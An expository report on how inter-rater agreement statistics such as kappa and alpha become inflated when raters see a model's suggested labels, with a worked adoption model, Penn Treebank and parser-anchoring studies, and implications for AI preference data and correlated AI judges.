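# What inter-rater agreement measures once raters have seen a model's suggested labels

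## What agreement between raters is meant to show

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same item the same label. A rater is anyone who assigns labels or scores, such as a doctor grading scans or a crowd worker deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers in linguistics, psychology, medicine and machine learning use agreement as evidence that a set of labels is reliable. This assumes that the raters judged independently, which is in doubt whenever they all see a model's suggested label first.

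*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) uses "Would you like some tea?" as an example of ambiguity, because it can be a request for information or an offer. If two raters in separate rooms read the sentence with only written guidelines and both choose "offer", each has given a blind label, meaning a label from a rater who has seen no suggestion for that item. Because the raters had no contact with each other, the most likely explanation for the match is that something in the sentence and the guidelines led both of them to choose "offer".

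If the same sentence appears on both screens under the words "suggested label: request for information" and both raters choose that label, their labels match again. But they may now match because both raters went along with the suggestion, and the match alone doesn't show whether they did. A suggestion here is any label, score or marked error that a model produces and the rater sees before deciding. Much of the literature calls it a pre-annotation.

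### Counting matches and correcting for chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It misleads because raters would match on some items by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a dialogue in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

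Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $A_o$ for observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Artstein and Poesio work it through for two raters who sort 100 utterances:

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
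|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters match on 20 + 50 items, so $A_o$ is 0.70. Rater A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and rater B 40% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items. For "request" the figure is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. This means the raters achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

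Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and on a numerical scale can treat a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5 (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). $D_e$ is calculated from all the raters' labels pooled together. The table above has 200 labels, 70 "statement" and 130 "request", and the raters disagree on 30 items, so Krippendorff's formula for two categories gives 1 − (199 × 30)/(70 × 130), or about 0.34.

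Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer alpha to kappa partly because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. As a result, systematic differences in how often two raters use each label can raise their kappa. In this table, the difference between alpha and kappa is negligible.

The threshold for acceptable agreement is a matter of convention. According to Artstein, computational linguists mostly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes accept lower ones. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, report a looser scale from medical statistics, on which values above about 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor. They add that those who first proposed such bands conceded that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

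### From agreement to reliability, and on to validity

Projects measure agreement between raters because they usually have no list of correct labels to check against, even though the guidelines are meant to define a correct label for each item. Researchers instead check something weaker, which is whether the process gives the same result when different people repeat it. Artstein reasons that agreement shows the labelling process is reliable, meaning reproducible, and that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Once raters agree well enough on a sample, a single rater can label the rest. Hayes and Krippendorff similarly say that if independent observers agree, one can be more comfortable treating their data as exchangeable with what another set of observers would have produced.

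The most important condition is that raters work independently. Artstein requires them to work apart so that their agreement comes from a shared understanding of the guidelines and not from discussing particular cases. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, likewise wants coders who do not communicate about their coding tasks. Both rules guard against discussion, but two raters who see the same suggested label can follow them and still not be independent, because the suggestion influences both of their labels.

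*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) shows how far agreement can move when raters stop working independently, in this case openly and on purpose. Two of the paper's authors relabelled 222 items on which language models had disagreed with a dataset's original labels, judging whether each text was factually consistent with its source. Each expert worked alone, without seeing the original label or the model's. They agreed on 75.7% of the items, for a kappa of 0.486 (in Fleiss's version, which pools the raters' label frequencies). They then discussed the items they had disagreed on, and kappa rose to 0.851. The discussion was meant to produce better labels and may well have done so, but only the 0.486 is evidence about whether a third expert, working alone, would have chosen the same labels.

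Kappa's chance correction removes only the agreement expected by chance, so it does not account for agreement that comes from a shared suggestion. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the chance term is calculated only from how often each rater used each label, on the assumption that the raters' reports are statistically independent.

Suppose the two raters in the table label the 100 utterances again with a model's suggestions on screen. They use each label exactly as often as before but now agree on 90 items (30 statements and 60 requests). Chance agreement is still 0.54 because the label totals have not changed, so kappa rises from 0.35 to 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78. Alpha also rises to 0.78, since its chance term comes from the label totals too. The raters could have produced the same table by studying the guidelines more closely. If both accept every suggestion, kappa is 1 however bad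 the model is, as long as the model uses more than one label. Otherwise, the increase in agreement depends on how often raters accept a suggestion they would not have chosen without seeing it. Agreement does rise in practice, for instance when linguists correct an automatic tagger's output instead of tagging from scratch.

The independence in kappa's formula also differs from the independence that the study design has to supply. Kappa's baseline is the agreement expected from an imaginary pair of raters whose labels are unrelated. Real raters should agree more than that, and the design has to ensure that the extra agreement comes from the items.

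Assisted labelling is also reproducible, in the sense that two new raters given the same suggestions will probably agree too. But they are reproducing the output of these guidelines together with this model. With a different model, the labels may change while agreement stays just as high.

Labels are valid if they capture what they are supposed to capture. Agreement alone does not establish this, because even blind raters can make the same mistakes. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to witnesses of an event who share a prejudice and are wrong in the same way. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labels for AI in education, warns that a team can agree perfectly and share one misconception. When raters are blind, a shared bias has to come from their training or background, so a team recruited elsewhere may not have it, but a model's suggestion can give the same bias to every team that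 sees it.

### Mistakes and genuine differences

Only some disagreement between raters is a defect. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) use "error" only for labels that a rater gave for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors. They call the remaining disagreement human label variation, which occurs when competent people read the same item differently, and no amount of training should change that.

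*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) puts the distinction into a statistical model. It represents rater $i$'s belief about the right label for item $j$ as a shared reading plus a personal deviation, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$. The label the rater enters also depends on the item's difficulty, the rater's stable habits, and passing conditions such as fatigue. Two people can disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive because their personal deviations differ, and each will give the same answer next week. Those deviations don't explain why one rater would call it offensive on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, a change that may come from passing conditions.

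A table of labels is not enough to tell the two apart. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four raters judged whether the second sentence followed from the first in 500 pairs, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. If a rater now rejected a label they had given, it counted as an error by that rater's own standard. Whether errors seemed to depend more on the item or on the rater changed with the standard used. Measured against the consensus label, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between raters (0.30). Measured against each rater's own later judgement, almost all the variation was between raters (1.19, compared with 0.05 between items).

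Suggested labels are hard to place in this scheme because they vary by item but are the same for every rater of a given item. A statistical model of this kind would therefore include their effect in the item terms, where it could not be distinguished from the raters' shared reading of the text.

There are both empirical and ethical reasons to keep genuine disagreement in the data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as more ratings are collected, which is hard to explain as noise. Xu and colleagues argue that a majority vote on something like hate speech erases minority views, and that variation is worth preserving for its own sake. The case is weaker when a task plausibly has one right answer, as in reading handwritten digits, and *Modernizing Ground Truth* notes that persistently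 low agreement is a risk for applications that need stable estimates. Showing raters the same suggested labels can remove both mistaken and genuine disagreement, because agreement rises just as much when a rater gives up a defensible minority reading as when a suggestion corrects a slip.

### Why projects show suggestions anyway

Raters are shown a model's suggested labels mostly because human labels are expensive and imperfect. Nahum and colleagues estimate that labelling by language model costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as labelling by people. They also found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of the items they sampled from four existing datasets, and their own lightly screened crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.07. Showing a model's label to a person who can overrule it seems like a sensible compromise, because checking a label should be faster than starting from nothing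 and the model may catch what a tired rater misses.

What people hope agreement shows can also shape how they read the results. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous video clips, reports an agreement score of 0.67 among raters with suggestions and 0.62 among raters without, and presents the gain as standardisation, with less noise and no change in meaning. Its main evidence is that the assisted raters stayed about as close to a consensus baseline as the unassisted raters did. But that baseline pooled the labels of all six raters of each video, so it cannot expose an error that most of them share.

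Seeing a model's suggested label can lead to anchoring or over-reliance. Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value the person saw beforehand, and it can help or hurt depending on whether that value was right. Over-reliance, which many authors call automation bias, is narrower. It occurs when a rater accepts a model's wrong output and so does worse than he or she would have done alone. A rater can be anchored without being lazy, and can over-rely on a model without trusting it much. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) sets out two hypotheses about why raters leave wrong suggestions uncorrected. One is that people correct less when a correction brings extra work, such as a follow-up question. The other is that the first few suggestions a rater sees determine how much he or she trusts the rest.

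### Labels that train and test AI systems

Much of the concern about shared suggestions arises because AI systems are built partly on human judgement. Preference data record which of two model outputs a rater judged better, and raters agree only modestly on this when they work without seeing suggested labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters compare pairs of chatbot responses, two raters to a pair, and found a weighted kappa of 0.40 on which response was better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters' preferences diverged on more than 30% of the examples across two public datasets. They traced most of these disagreements to matters like length, style or a vague prompt, and only a minority to outright errors.

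Developers train a reward model on preference data to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between the responses' scores, $P(A > B) = \mathrm{logistic}(r_A - r_B)$. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, and the formula does not distinguish between a preference the rater already held and one that came from a suggestion.

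Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, uses AI help so that people can judge AI outputs that are too hard for them to judge alone. The help may be a critique, a verdict or a list of marked errors, so these methods often deliberately show raters a model's suggestion while they decide. The hardest of these tasks may have no reference labels, which are labels that researchers treat as correct when they score raters or models. Agreement between the assisted raters is then one of the few things researchers can still measure.

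## How a shared suggestion raises agreement: a worked model

A shared suggestion raises agreement by an amount that depends on how often raters adopt it and how the suggestions relate to the labels the raters would have given anyway. A small probability model for yes/no labels expresses both relationships exactly. The derivation is original to this report, though most of its parts have precedents in work on diagnostic tests and voting.

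Suppose that a rater who saw no suggestion would say yes to item $i$ with probability $p_i$. This might be 0.95 for a clear case and 0.5 for a toss-up. The suggestion $s_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each rater adopts it with probability $a$, the adoption rate, and otherwise gives the label he or she would have given blind. The chance of a yes is then

$$q_i = a\,s_i + (1-a)\,p_i$$

The adoption rate $a$ is lower than the share of suggestions that raters leave unchanged, because raters often would have chosen the suggested label anyway. If raters would match 62.5% of the suggestions blind and $a$ is 0.5, they match 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81%, after seeing them.

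### From adoption to kappa

Take two raters who decide separately once the suggestion is on screen. Both say yes to item $i$ with probability $q_i^2$, and both say no with probability $(1-q_i)^2$. Write $\pi$ for the mean of $q$, which is the overall share of yes labels. Averaging over items gives the observed agreement:

$$A_o = 1 - 2\pi(1-\pi) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

Chance agreement is $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$, which equals $1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)$. Putting both into the formula for kappa leaves

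$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, defined kappa by this same ratio for independent observations, with each subject's own yes-probability in place of $q$. The choice of statistic matters little here because both raters in this model say yes equally often. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, compare formulas which imply that, in this case, Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same value as the number of items grows.

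Kraemer interprets kappa as a measure of how sensitive the observations are to differences between subjects. Suggestions vary from item to item, so the labels of raters who follow them do too, and kappa counts this variation as reliability.

Since $q$ is a weighted sum, its variance splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s) + (1-a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + 2a(1-a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,p)$$

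The suggestion term, $a^2\mathrm{Var}(s)$, adds to agreement even if the raters know nothing. The rater term, $(1-a)^2\mathrm{Var}(p)$, reflects the raters' own judgement and shrinks as adoption grows. The shared term, $2a(1-a)\mathrm{Cov}(s,p)$, is positive when the model tends to suggest yes where people would have said yes without it.

If the raters guess, so that $p_i$ is 0.5 for every item, and half the suggestions are yes, the rater and shared terms are zero and only the suggestion term remains. $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ and $\pi(1-\pi)$ are both 0.25, so kappa is $a^2$. An adoption rate of 0.8 then gives a kappa of 0.64, even though the raters contribute no information about the items. Kappa would still be 0.64 if the suggestions were coin tosses too, and the labels would then contain no information about the items from any source.

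### Raters and a model of equal skill

Now suppose half the items are truly yes, and the raters and the model are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. Then $p_i$ is 0.75 when the right answer is yes and 0.25 when it is no. $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 0.0625, so blind kappa is 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a formula for kappa in terms of accuracy for raters like these, which also yields 0.25.

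$\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is 0.25 and $\mathrm{Cov}(s,p)$ is 0.0625. With an adoption rate of 0.5, the suggestion term is 0.0625, the rater term is 0.0156 and the shared term is 0.0313. They sum to 0.109, so kappa is 0.44. On one of the verbal scales that Bland reproduces, agreement rises from "fair" to "moderate".

Accuracy does not change. When the model's suggestion is right, a rater is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 87.5%. When the suggestion is wrong, that probability is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The suggestion is right on three quarters of the items, so average accuracy is still 75%.

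| | Blind | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A single label is right | 75% | 75% |
| Both raters are right | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Both raters are wrong | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| The raters disagree | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.44 |

About half of the disagreements that disappeared became shared mistakes. If a project keeps only the labels on which both raters agree, 85% of those labels are right when the raters have seen suggestions, compared with 90% when they have not.

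The example is a case of a simpler rule. Suppose the suggestion behaves like the label of one more blind rater from the same pool, so that on each item it is yes with probability $p_i$. Then $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ equals $\pi(1-\pi)$, $\mathrm{Cov}(s,p)$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, and the formula collapses to

$$\kappa = \kappa_{\text{blind}} + a^2\,(1 - \kappa_{\text{blind}})$$

The suggestion closes a fraction $a^2$ of the gap between blind agreement and perfect agreement, whatever the mix of items. Because the adoption rate $a$ is squared, light adoption barely raises kappa (from 0.25 to 0.28 at $a$ = 0.2), while heavy adoption outweighs everything else that affects it. For the 100 utterances of the previous section, where kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.78, an adoption rate of about 0.82 would be enough to produce the rise, even if no one had studied the guidelines more closely.

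### When the rise is earned

If the model is more accurate than the raters, adopting its suggestions makes their labels more accurate, and some of the extra agreement reflects that improvement. Comparing assisted raters with equally accurate blind raters shows how much. On balanced items, blind raters with accuracy $A$ have a kappa of $(2A-1)^2$. The table varies the model's accuracy while holding the raters' unaided accuracy at 75% and the adoption rate at 0.5.

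| Model's accuracy | Accuracy of assisted labels | Kappa of assisted raters | Kappa of blind raters with that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 67.5% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 87.5% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Kappa rises from 0.25 in every row, even the top one, where a useless model lowers the raters' accuracy by 12.5 points. With a 90% model, most of the rise comes from better accuracy, which alone would bring kappa to 0.42. Shared errors add the remaining 0.09. This surplus is zero only with a perfect model. For a model with accuracy $m$, it is $4a^2m(1-m)$, which doesn't depend on the raters' own skill.

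Accuracy and agreement can also rise without a better model if raters are selective about which suggestions they adopt. If they adopt 60% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones, the model is still 75% accurate and average adoption is still 0.5, but rater accuracy rises to 82.5% and kappa to 0.49. Neither kappa nor the overall adoption rate shows whether raters adopted right suggestions more often than wrong ones.

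### When suggestions divide the raters

A suggestion can also create disagreement when one rater adopts it and the other does not. If 95% of raters would label an item correctly, two blind raters match on it about 90% of the time. If both raters instead see a wrong suggestion that each adopts with probability 0.5, each is right 47.5% of the time, and they match only about half the time.

Suppose the raters are 95% accurate on their own and the model is 75% accurate. At an adoption rate of 0.5, the raters' kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.68 and their accuracy falls to 85%. A drop in agreement therefore doesn't show that the raters resisted the model.

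Suggestions can also affect labels without changing kappa. If raters are 75% accurate and the model is 60% accurate, an adoption rate below about 0.29 lowers kappa slightly, and a higher rate raises it. At about 0.29, kappa is the same as when the raters were blind to the suggestions, but accuracy has fallen from 75% to 71%.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that all raters have the same blind probabilities and the same adoption rate, and that adoption is all or nothing. Real raters differ, and if two of them adopt at rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, the suggestion term becomes $a_1a_2\mathrm{Var}(s)$, which is zero when one of them is blind. In the 75% example, kappa between an assisted rater and a blind one is 0.25, the same as between two blind raters. Such comparisons are one way to estimate $a$, a topic covered in the discussion of study designs.

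The figures for the 75% example also depend on the items being balanced. If only 10% of the items are truly yes, blind kappa for 75% raters is 0.11, and the same suggestions at the same adoption rate raise it to 0.33.

The assumption most likely to fail is that raters adopt suggestions equally often on every item. Raters presumably rely on suggestions most when they are unsure, and two raters tend to be unsure about the same items. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and that the raters and the model always label the easy ones correctly and guess on the hard ones. Blind accuracy is 75% and blind kappa is 0.5. If raters adopt half of all suggestions regardless of difficulty, kappa rises to 0.63. If they ignore suggestions on the easy items and always adopt them on the hard ones, average adoption is still 0.5, but kappa is 1. Accuracy is 75% in every case, so the raters can agree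 perfectly while a quarter of their labels are wrong. An adoption rate averaged over all items therefore understates the effect on kappa when raters adopt suggestions mostly on the hard ones.

Uneven item difficulty also raises agreement, even without a suggestion, because it makes raters' errors coincide on the hard items. Blind raters had a kappa of 0.25 in the earlier example and have 0.5 here, though their accuracy is the same in both. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, describes the same effect in clinical practice, where patients close to a diagnostic cut-off are likely to be misclassified in the same way, especially by clinicians who trained alike.

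### Correlated errors in diagnosis, panels and votes

Medical statisticians have long faced a version of this problem when no perfect test for a disease exists, and they estimate the error rates of imperfect tests from the pattern of agreement between them. They usually assume conditional independence, meaning that once the patient's true state is fixed, one test's result carries no information about another's. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, build kappa on this assumption and acknowledge that nuisance factors often violate it.

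A shared suggestion is such a factor. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) introduces a hidden variable that affects two tests at once. It finds that when this variable has two values, the covariance it induces depends on the product of its effects on the two tests' accuracy. In the adoption model, the hidden variable is whether the suggestion is right. Each rater's accuracy is higher by $a$ when it is right (87.5% rather than 37.5% in the example), and the covariance is $a^2m(1-m)$. Dividing by 0.25 gives the surplus kappa. In the study's simulations, ignoring the dependence usually caused little bias, even for moderate effects, but the 50-point difference in this example is more than moderate.

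In Torrance's simulations with three or four observers, ignoring the dependence between errors led the method to underestimate the error rates of observers whose errors were linked and overestimate those of any independent observers. A blind rater on a team of assisted ones would therefore tend to appear to be the least accurate, because they don't share the others' mistakes.

Adding raters helps less than it seems to. A standard correction converts $n$ raters whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

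$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

When the raters and the model are equally accurate, $\rho$ in the adoption model equals $a^2$, where $a$ is the adoption rate. At an adoption rate of 0.5, ten raters are equivalent to about 3.1 independent raters, and adding more raters never raises that number above four.

Researchers have measured correlations of this size among AI judges, which share habits from training rather than a suggested label. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompts), which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 among three models that were more accurate and came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, on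 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty, at least as measured by how much the human labels varied, explained little of the shortfall.

*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) studies the same adoption rule in voting. Each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise follows their "inner voice", a set-up taken from Boland, Proschan and Tong. The paper derives a threshold of influence above which a large group can no longer be relied on to outvote a mistaken leader. For raters who are right 75% of the time on their own, the threshold is an adoption rate of one third. At an adoption rate of 0.5, the majority of three assisted raters is right on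 80% of the items, against 84% for three blind raters. As the group grows, the blind majority approaches 100% accuracy, while the assisted majority approaches 75% because its label almost always matches the model's.

Someone who treated those votes as independent would also be very confident in the wrong answers. On a typical item with a wrong suggestion, about 62 of 100 assisted raters give the wrong label. If their judgements were independent and 75% accurate, a margin of 24 votes would mean odds of $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion to one, in favour of that label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove more generally that under a persistent shared bias, a system that updates as if judgements were independent can become arbitrarily confident in an incorrect label. They also identify conditions under which having another reviewer inspect the existing label cannot reveal the error,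 and conditions under which obtaining a fresh label can.

Evidence that people adopt what they are shown comes from routine medical work, where they saw a colleague's decision rather than a model's. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women screened in England. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms in turn. When the first reader recalled a woman for further tests, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. Blinding the second reader lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in how many cancers the readers found.

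## Grammar annotation: correcting a parser's output

Linguists have corrected machine-made labels on a large scale since at least 1989, when work began on the Penn Treebank, a collection of American English sentences with grammatical labels. It grew to more than 4.5 million words in its first three years. A program called a tagger labeled each word with a part of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, and raters then corrected the tags. In later projects, raters corrected the output of parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on.

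### The Penn Treebank experiment

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports an experiment from the start of the project that compared correcting a tagger's output with tagging from scratch. Four raters with graduate training in linguistics worked on eight samples of 2,000 words. Each rater tagged four samples by hand and then corrected the tagger's output on the other four.

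Two raters gave a word different tags 7.2% of the time when tagging by hand and 4.1% of the time when correcting a tagger's output. One text was full of a placeholder for chemical formulas that the guidelines didn't cover, and excluding it lowers the second figure to 3.5%. Later authors quote the 7.2% and 3.5% as agreement rates of 92.8% from scratch and 96.5% with a tagger. Correcting was also more than twice as fast, taking 20 minutes per 1,000 words instead of 44.

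Marcus and colleagues also compared each rater's tags with a benchmark because consistency, they wrote, "tells us nothing about the validity" of the corrections. Raters were wrong on 5.4% of words when tagging and on 4.0% when correcting. The team concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) write in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* that this experiment first justified correcting machine output, and that treebanks for German, French, Arabic and many other languages followed the same method.

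Two features of the experiment favoured correcting over tagging from scratch. First, every rater tagged before correcting, after training that included 15 hours of correcting and only 6 of tagging. Second, the team made the benchmark by converting and hand-correcting the existing tags of the Brown Corpus, which the tagger had also learned from. If the tagger had learned a mistake from those tags and the team had missed it in the benchmark, a rater who left the mistake unchanged would have been counted as right.

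Even if the figures are taken at face value, mistakes fell by only about a quarter, while disagreements fell by more than two fifths. Two raters who each mis-tag 5.4% of words make 10.8 mistakes per 100 words between them. A mistake that only one of them makes produces a disagreement, and there were 7.2 disagreements per 100 words. The other 3.6 mistakes must be 1.8 matching pairs, assuming that the raters rarely made different mistakes on the same word. The same calculation for correcting gives about 2 matching pairs per 100 words. So correcting reduced the mistakes that only one rater made, but shared mistakes, which agreement cannot reveal, were about as common as before.

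Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, built a treebank of medieval Latin inventories by correcting a parser's output on 1,804 sentences and retraining the parser after each of nine rounds. Pizzorno changed the analysis of 54% of words at first and of 14% to 18% in later rounds, and recommends using this rate to decide when to stop. However, the rate would also fall if the rater came to accept more of the parser's output. Accuracy rose on a separate set of 200 sentences, but Pizzorno had also made that set by correcting parser output. Pizzorno was the only rater, so inter-rater agreement could not be measured.

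### One sentence, three sets of reference labels

Berzak and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how much a parser's output biases raters' annotations towards it. Their five raters were MIT students who had trained for two months and then spent five months building a treebank of learner English. The test material was 360 sentences from essays by learners of English.

For each sentence, one rater labelled every word from scratch and a second corrected that work. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. This produced three sets of reference labels for the same text. The fifth rater did no labelling at this stage and acted as a judge later. The researchers assigned these roles at random for each sentence, so no set was likely to be better just because a better rater had made it. Raters who were correcting did not know whether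 a person or a program had produced the labels. They also had to delete a marker on each line to approve it, which made it harder to accept labels by oversight.

The study scores parsers by labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which a parser gives both the right head (the word it depends on) and the right relation to that head. In "you need help", the word "help" depends on "need" as its direct object. In an example from the paper, the suggested analysis linked "help" to "need" but tagged "help" as a verb and gave it the wrong relation. This would count as an error under the labelled score but as correct under the unlabelled attachment score, which checks only the head.

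| Reference labels made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers tie on the human-based labels. Each parser leads on the labels made from its own output, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by 3.5. Anyone who had only one of the parser-based sets would have concluded that the parser whose output the raters had corrected was the better one. The same problem arises when language models are scored on labels that began as their own suggestions.

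Each parser's gain is partly specific to that parser and partly shared by both. Turbo scores 6.87 points higher on its own set than on the human-based set. It keeps 2.13 points of that gain on the set made from RBG's output, although the raters who made that set had not seen Turbo's analysis of the sentence. This is because the two parsers gave the same head and relation for 87% of words, so a rater who accepted one of RBG's choices was often accepting Turbo's as well. The remaining 4.74 points are specific to Turbo. RBG's gain of 5.82 points splits into 2.81 shared and 3.01 specific. Comparing two parsers shows only the specific part, and this limit matters for any study design with two sources of suggestions.

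These scores also let us estimate the adoption rate $a$ from the worked model. The human-based labels differ from Turbo's output on 17.71% of words, while labels made by correcting that output differ from it on 10.84%. In the model, the second figure is $(1-a)$ times the first, so $a$ is about 0.39 for Turbo and, by the same calculation, about 0.32 for RBG. Trained raters who had to approve every line still adopted roughly a third of the suggestions they would otherwise have changed.

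The human-based labels were not entirely blind, although this estimate treats them as if they were. The second rater saw the first rater's labels and left about 95% of them unchanged. The human-based set may therefore contain mistakes by the first rater that the second rater missed and a parser had avoided. Some of the parsers' extra points could be deserved, but the scores alone cannot show how many.

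### What the judges preferred

The fifth rater settled this by ranking the competing labels wherever the three sets differed. The labels appeared in random order, without their sources. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this rater preferred the human-based label.

| Human-based label compared with | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo-based label, all differences | 64 | 64 | 62 |
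| RBG-based label, all differences | 57 | 61 | 58 |
| A choice that only Turbo had made | 85 | 79 | 81 |
| A choice that only RBG had made | 74 | 78 | 78 |
| A choice that both parsers had made | 52 | 58 | 52 |

The last three rows cover only parser choices that a rater had approved. When just one parser had made the choice, judges preferred the human-based label about four times in five. These raters had mostly let through something worse than a person working without the parser would have written. When both parsers had made the choice, judges were almost evenly split on parts of speech and relations, and leaned slightly towards the human-based label on heads. (The two figures of 52%, and the 57% for RBG, are not statistically distinguishable from an even split.)

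The inflation specific to one parser therefore looks like real damage, but the inflation shared by both is harder to interpret. An even split could mean that the parsers were right as often as the person was, or that both readings were defensible. The judges had also practised on sentences from the English Web Treebank, which was used to train both parsers, so the judges may have picked up some of the same conventions.

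Berzak and colleagues propose a hybrid method, in which raters review only the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This would avoid most of the choices that judges disliked. But any wrong suggestions that remained would be mistakes the parsers share, and Kohli's results with nine models show how often models can all agree on a wrong label.

How judges rank the two kinds of label depends on how good the parser is. In *THIVLVC*, Pommeret, Wagret and Deret (2026) used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to revise a conventional parser's analysis of Latin texts. Two raters then compared the model's labels with the reference labels at 300 points where the labels differed, without knowing which was which. Both raters favoured the same label in 167 cases, a nearly even split of 89 for the model and 78 for the reference. Some of the reference labels were inconsistent,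 with the same verb and preposition analysed in two different ways. Nobody had corrected the model's output, so the study doesn't measure anchoring, but it shows that we can't assume people will prefer human-based labels to those from newer systems.

### Agreement without parser output

Berzak and colleagues measured how well raters agree when no parser is involved, using 300 newswire sentences from the part of the Penn Treebank that researchers usually test parsers on. Two raters labelled each sentence from scratch. Two others then each corrected one of the two versions, so the final labels had no common starting point.

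| Agreement (%) | From scratch | After independent review |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.78 | 95.65 |
| Head | 93.07 | 94.17 |
| Head and relation | 88.32 | 90.33 |

The reviewers started from different people's work, so a shared suggestion can't explain the rise in agreement. It more likely came from removing slips. Even after this extra round, agreement on parts of speech was below the 96.5% that the Penn Treebank raters reached when correcting a tagger's output at the start of their project. The texts and raters differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Berzak and colleagues did not measure agreement between raters who corrected the same parser's output, so their study shows directly that the output biases raters' labels, but it doesn't show the rise in agreement that this bias should cause.

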